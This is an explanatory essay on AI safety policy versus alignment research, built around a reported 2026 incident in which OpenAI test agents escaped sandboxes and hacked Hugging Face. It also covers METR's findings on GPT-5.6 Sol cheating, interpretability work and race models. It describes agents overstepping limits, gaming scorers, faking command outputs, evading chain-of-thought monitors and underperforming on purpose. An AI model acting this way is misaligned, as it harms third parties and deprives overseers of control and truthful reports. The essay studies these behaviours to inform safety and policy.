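# Can Regulation or Technical Research Make Advanced AI Safe?

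## What do regulation and technical research each contribute to AI safety?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through deliberate misuse or as a side effect of its spread. Scientists and engineers study AI systems and try to change how they behave. Governments, courts, companies and campaigners try to settle who may build such systems, on what conditions, and who is responsible for the damage they cause. People in the field disagree about which of these two kinds of work safety depends on. The question has become more urgent as frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have begun to carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

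Part of the disagreement comes from how developers make these models. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, so when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. A frontier model instead consists of billions of numbers set during training. Developers first have the model predict the next word across a vast body of text, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. In post-training they use reinforcement learning, which means giving the model tasks, scoring the results and letting the algorithm strengthen whatever led to a high score. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says post-training shapes much of a model's behaviour. Developers choose the texts, tasks and scoring but don't write the resulting behaviour, and nobody can learn what a model will pursue by reading its code.

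A score also only approximates what the developer wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the score in a way nobody intended. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a boat-racing game from a decade earlier in which the AI player learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finished the course.

### Alignment and governance

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems aligned and to find out whether they are. Researchers check for alignment largely through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, but how much these tests can show is disputed.

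AI governance covers the laws, institutions, agreements and company policies that determine how AI is built and used. It is broader than regulation because it also includes rules companies set for themselves, such as when to halt a test. Technical AI governance lies between governance and technical research. It consists of tools and analysis for writing, checking and enforcing rules about AI, such as a method for verifying how much computation a data centre has used to train a model.

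### Three sources of harm

An AI system may pursue aims that nobody intended. An AI coding agent told to make a failing test pass might delete the test, and a far more capable system might resist its operators' attempts to switch it off. Only technical work can remove this fault, because it lies in what the model learned. A legislature can order companies to sell only aligned models, but companies would still need a method for making them, and regulators would need a way to test compliance. Governments can limit exposure to misaligned systems by keeping them away from critical networks, requiring close monitoring, or forbidding developers to build them.

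Misuse is a different problem because the system is doing what its user wants. Aligning a model with its user gives no protection when that user is a fraudster. Developers can train models to refuse some requests and can add filters, which is also technical work. But someone still has to decide whom to refuse, and a person with a copy of an openly published model can often train the refusals away. Preventing misuse therefore depends in large part on access rules, policing and criminal law.

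Damage may also build up from the actions of many systems and actors, even if no single system is at fault. Competing companies may each cut testing time because the others have. Employers may replace staff faster than people can find new work. Making one model better aligned does little about either problem. These are matters for competition law, labour policy and agreements among companies or states. Researchers contribute mainly by measuring these problems and studying how AI systems behave in groups.

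### The regulator's instruments

Governments have a fairly standard set of instruments for dangerous products and activities, and all of them could apply to AI.

- Disclosure rules make a company publish or report specified facts, such as test results and serious incidents.
- Registration obliges a developer to tell an authority who it is and what it is building, without having to ask permission.
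- Licensing forbids an activity until an authority has approved it, and the authority can later withdraw its approval.
- Audit gives an outside examiner access to a company's records, systems or models in order to check its claims.
- Liability lets injured parties or the state take a company to court over harm, which gives the company a financial reason to prevent it.
- Emergency orders let an authority halt a system or a training run at once, before a full hearing.
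- Bans prohibit an activity with no set end, unlike a pause, which is a temporary stop.

Most of these regulations require a way to assess a model. An authority cannot sensibly license a model it cannot assess, and an auditor needs something to measure. Both depend on researchers for the methods.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Agents here are models that work through a task by themselves, running commands and reading the results.

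OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking skill. In each task, the agent gets a program with a specified weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. To measure the upper limit of the models' ability, OpenAI left off safeguards that it uses on its public products and relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without open internet access. The agents could still reach one shared service, a store of software packages. Many of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

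On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task used folder names in the package store to write a request for help. Other agents found it and replied. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but by 13 July roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of frontier models.

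Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they began to look for ways to fool it. They reached the internet through flaws in the package store, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials there. The next day agents uploaded malicious datasets that caused Hugging Face's servers to run their commands. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 production servers and, OpenAI reports, downloaded four private code repositories. The attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how a flag was obtained and would have accepted the ones they already had.

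These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the investigators could read it. Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task. One wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI never meant to release, so the same training probably produced both the agents that attacked and those that refused.

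Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, using its own monitoring software. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI system and said that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved. The event looked like misuse to the company, which supposed that an attacker had either broken the restrictions on a commercial model or chosen an open one that had none. Safety filters on commercial models also hindered the defence by blocking the attack logs that the company's analysts submitted, so the analysts had to switch to a model that they could run on their own machines.

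OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its own responsibility by asking the victim for help.

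OpenAI and the outside investigators both published reports on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They also found that agents had developed ways to falsify records of their actions. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those examined, contained faked command outputs. All the fakes they found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning about them concerned the automated scorer rather than human readers.

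The inquiry was limited in scope. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators could not query the main model, and they had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack, to do most of the reading. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also appears, objected to these limits. One proposed a law requiring AI companies to admit investigators after any incident above a set severity and to give them the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has.

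### A failure of training and a failure of oversight

OpenAI at first treated the episode as mainly a security breach. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it later attributed the episode to models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

The evidence for that reading comes from training records that OpenAI searched after the attack. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents probed increasingly often for hidden files, network settings and evaluation code, and the training reinforced this behaviour. One agent, told to recreate a software package, exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to the July behaviour, and no outsider has checked the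 records.

The evaluation's scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined it with two co-authors, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian retelling of a Fortune article. An agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating, so trying to cheat carried no extra penalty.

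Oversight failed at points that did not require a deep understanding of the model. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet against the rules. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic took down the package store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, although its incident response leaders had not understood what the messages between agents meant.

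The company also had software that scans agents' written reasoning for misconduct, but had not used it on these tests. According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. In another test after the event, the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of over 100. OpenAI produced both results itself, when its staff already knew what to look for. Still, the results suggest that the company could have prevented this particular attack without first finding out what its model valued. Doing so would still have relied on research, since researchers had to develop the monitor.

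OpenAI's staff made all of these decisions, and the law came in afterwards. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Legislators drafted bills. California sued on 16 November for public nuisance and unfair competition, seeking an injunction and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegations, and the incidents in the larger figure were not necessarily all successful attacks.

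Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. If so, enforceable duties of care would have done much to prevent it. OpenAI's spokesperson replied, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that every major AI lab has run into the same challenge, which would mean that a more careful company would have seen much the same behaviour in its own models. A later episode partly supports both views. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent again escaped its sandbox during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours.

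### Four positions

Some people think regulation is enough. Societies control many things they do not fully understand, and closer supervision would probably have stopped the July attack. Governments can require that supervision and ban anything nobody can supervise. But regulation may not be enough if a sufficiently capable system can defeat any control designed by people who do not understand it, or if governments cannot or will not act.

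Those who think research suffices argue that a company that knew how to make reliably aligned models would have strong commercial reasons to do so, since few customers want a product that attacks third parties. Until someone knows how, they argue, no company could comply with a law requiring it. They still have to explain how research alone would address misuse and the damage that many well-behaved systems do together.

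A third position is that safety needs both, because researchers supply the methods and tests, while regulators make companies use them and perhaps give researchers more time to develop them. In practice, rules written too early may fix the wrong tests in law, and slowing AI development may or may not help researchers make it safer.

The remaining position is that neither regulation nor technical research will come in time. OpenAI expects that many other models, including openly available ones, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July. If alignment research and legislation both take many years, dangerous systems may be in wide use before either is ready. Some who expect this want a pause or a ban, but others doubt that governments could agree on one fast enough.

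## How well do researchers understand what AI models value and do?

Each of these positions depends partly on how much researchers can learn about a model. They can watch what it does in tests, read the reasoning it writes down, study its internal calculations, or train it towards an intended aim and check the result. An aim here is a tendency to steer towards some outcome across many situations, and a model can have one without anything like human desires. Researchers know a good deal about how models behave but much less about the aims behind that behaviour.

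### Behavioural evaluations

In a behavioural evaluation, testers put a model in a situation, record what it does and score the result. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses this method to look for sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which four models worked as research assistants inside an AI company, where a misaligned model could quietly damage safety research. Companies run larger sets of tests. Anthropic put its Claude Opus 5.5 model through an automated audit of roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026).

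A model could get a perfect score on such an audit and still fail in rare cases. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts its true failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 2,000 trials the limit is 0.15%, so a model that passed them all could still fail 1,500 times in a million tasks. The limit holds only for tasks like those in the test, and only if the model behaves the same way outside it.

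Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, casts doubt on that last condition. It may change the model's behaviour, much as some diesel cars ran cleanly only during emissions checks. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that further training increased how often a model put this awareness into words. Testers therefore cannot assume that a single measurement of awareness will hold as training continues.

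A model may also recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found significant rates of evaluation awareness in its Mythos 5 model, which did not always express that awareness in words. A model that spots a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so awareness alone does not prove misconduct. But testers cannot tell from the score alone whether the model behaved differently. Souly and colleagues therefore studied separately whether their models could distinguish tests from real use and whether they tended to do so.

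Developers can try to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that it has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a sensible addition because the Hugging Face attack began with agents stuck on them. The weakness is that testers learned to include them only after that attack.

### One model, three scores

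Cheating by models complicates even the tests that measure only ability. METR publishes each model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. To measure it, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article on the AI news site Transformer.

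In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed code into its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
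|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR's usual rule measures how much the model gets done while obeying instructions. It may understate ability, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks honestly had it found no shortcut. Counting the cheating attempts as successes may overstate ability, because breaking a test doesn't show that a model can do weeks of work. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which makes the interval very wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and adds that the wording of the instructions can also change how often a model cheats.

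If a law imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual scoring rule but covered under either alternative. Legislators would have to specify the scoring rule as well as the threshold, and companies would have a reason to lobby over both. METR did conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

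### Reading a model's written reasoning

The written reasoning that helped investigators explain the Hugging Face attack is called a chain of thought. People or monitoring software can read it and may catch a plan before the model carries it out. This monitoring is most useful on hard tasks, where a model needs the written steps to keep track of its work.

A model's written reasoning is not a complete record, however, and training can make it less reliable. If a developer penalises a model for incriminating reasoning, the model may learn to leave out that reasoning but behave the same way. METR credits OpenAI with refraining from this kind of training. Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" check on AI agents.

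Later results support that description. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text, and stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. It still concludes that researchers need ways to audit alignment that don't rely only on the chain of thought.

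OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. This may well be a real improvement, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of one when the model has also become harder to monitor, at least if the flags depend partly on what it writes.

METR had described this problem in its June report. It found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches and reports such behaviour would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. It cited incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. By this reasoning, a clean record can mean that training has removed a fault or that the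 model now hides it, and outsiders need access to a company's internal systems to tell which.

A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning it writes down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped architecture, which can pass information through the same layers several times before producing text. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. One company can keep its own models legible, but only an agreement or a law can stop its competitors from giving up legibility for better performance.

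### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers try to work out what these numbers represent, which could reveal things that do not appear in the model's test behavior or written reasoning.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool developed at Anthropic for reading a model's activations. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each output of a calculation changes after a small change to each input. The researchers measure how activations affect what the model eventually writes and average the effect over many contexts. They can then take the activations from a new piece of text and list the concepts the model is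 ready to put into words, including those it never mentions.

The concepts the lens picks out lie in a band of the model's middle layers. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) summarises the paper as finding that the model can report these concepts, reason with them and use them flexibly, while most of its processing runs automatically and is not available for these uses. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with global workspace theory, which describes how the human brain makes a small part of its activity available for deliberate thought.

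Outsiders have examined the work to some extent. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* is a commentary that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote after several rounds of exchange with an author of Anthropic's paper. Anthropic's team revised its paper partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer for a general audience, includes a small reproduction of the method on an open model and cautions that the findings do not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences.

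Interpretability could improve safety by letting researchers notice a concept such as "this is a test" even if the model does not write it down. Anthropic has already used it to study misconduct by Mythos 5, which sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive. A behavioural test would have recorded the actions without showing whether they were knowing violations or mistakes. The two probably need different remedies, since better information may prevent a mistake but won't stop a model from breaking a rule it already recognises.

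The lens is much less useful for ruling something out. It finds what the model could put into words, but a harmful habit may operate in the larger part of the processing, which the lens does not cover. Its findings are also open to interpretation. If the concept "fraud" is active while a model reads a company's accounts, the model may be planning a fraud or may have noticed one. Researchers can use the lens to check particular suspicions, but they cannot yet list all of a model's aims.

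### Training a model towards an aim

Developers also try to instil the aims they want. They may train a model on examples of good behaviour, or use preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of answers to make it more likely to produce the better one. To learn whether this has worked, they must test the model's behaviour in situations the training did not cover.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a large trial of such methods in which AI agents did the research. The trial covered ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about half an hour and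 submitted the result to a separate program for scoring. It then read the results of all five agents' attempts and tried again.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean to combine the benchmark results for each failure. The mean drops to zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not score well by improving on one and neglecting the others. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, and hid one benchmark per failure from the agents.

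For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved on the original model's score on the hidden benchmark. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison favors the automated researchers, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

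In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations and tasks designed to draw out bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce failures they know how to measure, and can do so with few resources. It is weaker evidence about models' aims, because a model that does better on deception tests may have become more honest or may have learned what such tests look like. The hidden benchmarks and the audits make the second explanation less plausible, although another Claude model both conducted and graded the main audits. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other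 tasks. This is a serious gap, because OpenAI found that this kind of training had reinforced its agents' probing for hidden files and evaluation code. The models also became less useful in one respect, as their scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by as much as 12 points. The check on general ability was too coarse to detect a drop of that size.

The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the software that reviewed their proposals. No cheating attempt became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

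Automated safety research is easier to trust when a benchmark can show whether a fix worked. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines research that people have to judge for themselves, such as arguments that a model is safe. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among them would add little assurance. The paper warns that people could combine even correct results into an overconfident safety assessment. Chen and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to this kind of research, or to failures that nobody has yet built a test for.

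### Why Anthropic rates the risk from Opus 5.5 as low

A company that releases a model has to judge its risks from all this evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to an assessment from the month before for the reasoning.

That assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), mainly analyses Mythos 5 and another model labelled Model 2. It resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from the faults it knows about is small. It considers a model very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. It also relies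 on monitoring, sandboxes and human review of code to limit the damage if it is wrong.

Anthropic gives four grounds for the claim about unnoticed misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment tests. It says two of these, taken alone, make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not all fail together. Suppose three checks each miss a hidden aim one time in five. All three will miss it one time in 125 if they fail independently, but one time in five if the same weakness causes every miss. Evaluation awareness could be such a weakness, since it would distort tests of earlier models as well as new ones. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company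 believes.

The recent history of the rating also calls for caution. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied partly on a comparison with Fable 5, which the company had already rated as very low risk. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall and no more worrying in its alignment, so any error about Fable 5 would have carried over into the new rating. By 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised the risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Anthropic was right to change the rating, but it did so in response to unexpected behaviour, which suggests that it had been too confident in the earlier one.

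In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far on the company's behavioural audit, and it was much less likely than recent Claude models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. In separate tests without the safeguards used on the public product, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. These results are compatible because a model can stay within its user's instructions and still help a user who means harm.

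Outside testing of Opus 5.5 was limited. METR (2026) evaluated the model before its release, under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access and five tasks. It examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development, but did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic also names a second outside tester, Frontier Design. In explaining its risk ratings, however, the company cites external testing for its conclusion about AI research and its own Risk Report for its conclusion about misalignment. The Risk Report includes a review by Claude. That review may have found errors in the argument, but it is hardly independent evidence about Claude.

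METR's June evaluation of Sol had similar constraints. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### What a regulator could ask a company to prove

A regulator can already demand good evidence that a dangerous capability is present, because one verified demonstration is enough. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A government inspector could ask for a demonstration, have an independent team repeat it, and impose restrictions based on the result without first establishing what the model values.

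Regulators could also require a company to disclose which tests it ran, how it scored cheating, whether its monitors cover all internal use and whether it trains models against their written reasoning. They could reasonably ask for narrow claims about behaviour too. For example, a company can show that a new model breaks a stated rule less often than the old one in a specified set of tests, provided that an outsider can rerun them.

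It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than to show that it has one. Testers may have missed a better way to elicit the capability, and OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when told to. Tests also become too easy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*, objected that models now reach the top of Anthropic's tests for autonomy, so the company has to rely on its own judgement. A regulator could still accept a negative finding for a limited period, with a margin for error and a requirement to retest when better methods appear.

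No company can yet prove that a model has no dangerous aims. The proof would have to cover every situation the model might meet, including those it can distinguish from a test, and no available method can do that. If regulators strictly enforced a law requiring such proof, it would amount to a ban on frontier models. If they did not, companies would probably submit ratings like Anthropic's "low", and officials would have little basis for rejecting them. A more workable law would base duties on capabilities that testers can demonstrate, and require containment and monitoring in case the model's aims are bad.

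## Could technical research make AI safe without regulation?

Some people conclude from the same gaps in the evidence that legislation can wait. They argue that if nobody can yet show that a model's aims are safe, money and talent should go to the researchers trying to find out how. Their case also depends on companies using what the researchers discover, and much of the debate is about whether competing companies would.

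### The case for research alone

A law cannot produce a method for removing hidden aims from AI, though a government can fund the research to find one. Once researchers publish a method, other developers can copy it without a treaty or a vote. If it were both reliable and cheap, regulators would have little left to enforce.

If research produced a safety method, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it, since customers want products that obey. But this incentive is weaker for faults that customers are unlikely to notice, such as one that appears once in ten million tasks, and for harm to people other than the customer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats this as an ordinary externality, in which a lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner but bears only part of the extra danger, because a catastrophe would also destroy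 what its rivals have at stake.

A more ambitious argument for putting research first is that aligned systems might make seemingly intractable political problems manageable. They might draft agreements between rival states, check whether each side was complying, or forecast the effects of a policy before anyone enacted it. But this help would not be available while companies were still competing to build the first such system.

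### Casper's objection and the replies

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, set out the main objection in 2025. He argued that alignment is enough for safety only if the combined effects of many systems cause no catastrophe and the people who control AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He considers both conditions highly uncertain. He expects AI to spread, as transformative technologies have tended to, so that some frontier developers will almost inevitably be malicious or reckless. An aligned system would do what those developers want, just as it would for anyone else.

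Casper compares AI with nuclear technology, where engineers have more or less solved the equivalent of alignment. Reactors reliably produce energy and warheads reliably destroy cities when their operators want them to. The danger of nuclear war remains for institutional reasons, not technical ones. Casper concludes that the field should prioritize government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

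The comparison with nuclear weapons is a good argument that alignment alone would not make AI safe. It is a weaker guide to how much effort alignment deserves, because the danger from nuclear weapons became mainly political only after engineers had made them reliable. Warheads also have no tendency to pursue goals of their own, and alignment research is meant to remove that tendency from AI.

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, says hardly anyone in his field believes a technical solution would be enough. He does think one is necessary, because without it people would eventually know how to build powerful systems that are indifferent to human life, and doing so would be profitable. He thinks that to avoid extinction, people must either never build superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) or both work out adequate safety practices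 and get the relevant developers to follow them. He considers all of these very hard.

Byrnes draws his own comparison with BSL-4, the highest of four containment standards for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. He says that some virologists do risky work under weaker precautions, but that this doesn't make inventing BSL-4 a waste of time. He wants some people to make high containment cheaper and easier to use, others to press laboratories to adopt it, and others to argue against the riskiest experiments. Casper answered that he also values BSL-4 and does not oppose alignment solutions, but he objected that frontier companies and their allies give alignment more attention than its usefulness justifies.

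The two men now agree that alignment is not sufficient, but they still disagree about whether it needs to improve. Casper thinks it more likely than not that existing methods are already good enough, and that people following the best safety practices of their time would be very unlikely to trigger an AI catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence for both sides. OpenAI had left its monitoring software off, so it was not following the best available practice. But no malicious person directed the agents, and hundreds of them joined an attack that many had recognised as outside their task, which is hard to reconcile with alignment already being good enough.

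Another reply to Casper disputed his picture of an endless institutional struggle. The critic argued that people could solve most coordination problems if they were smarter, so AI systems far more competent than humans would transform today's institutions, probably within a few decades. The critic saw the urgent task as getting through those decades with systems that remain under control or share human aims. Casper suspected that this view relies on a small regime taking control from ordinary institutions, and warned that people could use it to justify harmful actions. The critic denied wanting or needing such a takeover.

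Nobody can settle this disagreement by experiment yet. The answer depends on why people fail to coordinate. Better advice should help a good deal if they misjudge the facts or cannot design a workable agreement. But if they understand the situation and still gain by defecting, a smarter adviser may just help each side compete. Economists and political scientists have built models of AI races to study this second possibility.

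### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and some maximum. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

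A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, and both know these figures. To overtake A, team B must set its safety below A's by slightly more than the gap of 0.3. B therefore compares two payoffs:

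- staying behind: A's safety × (1 − *e*)
- overtaking: A's safety − 0.3

If enmity is 0.5 and A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B gets 0.4 by staying behind and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it cuts its precautions and wins. A can prevent this by reducing its own safety to 0.6, which makes the chance of disaster 40%. Both of B's options are then worth 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety level settles at the gap divided by the enmity, or at 1 if the gap is larger than the enmity. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, although neither team is less skilled.

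The overall risk is the average risk across all possible capabilities. The figures below come from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with capability ranging from 0 to 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
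| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in all of these cases. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about where they stand, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions sharply. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* qualifies this result with a later model, in which states that learn about their rivals may find that they are close and drastically reduce safety, or that they are far apart and compete less. For this reason, public knowledge is generally less risky than private knowledge in that model, though with exceptions. Under either model, a superhuman adviser that only told each side where it stood might not make the race safer. To do that, it would have to help the teams make enforceable promises.

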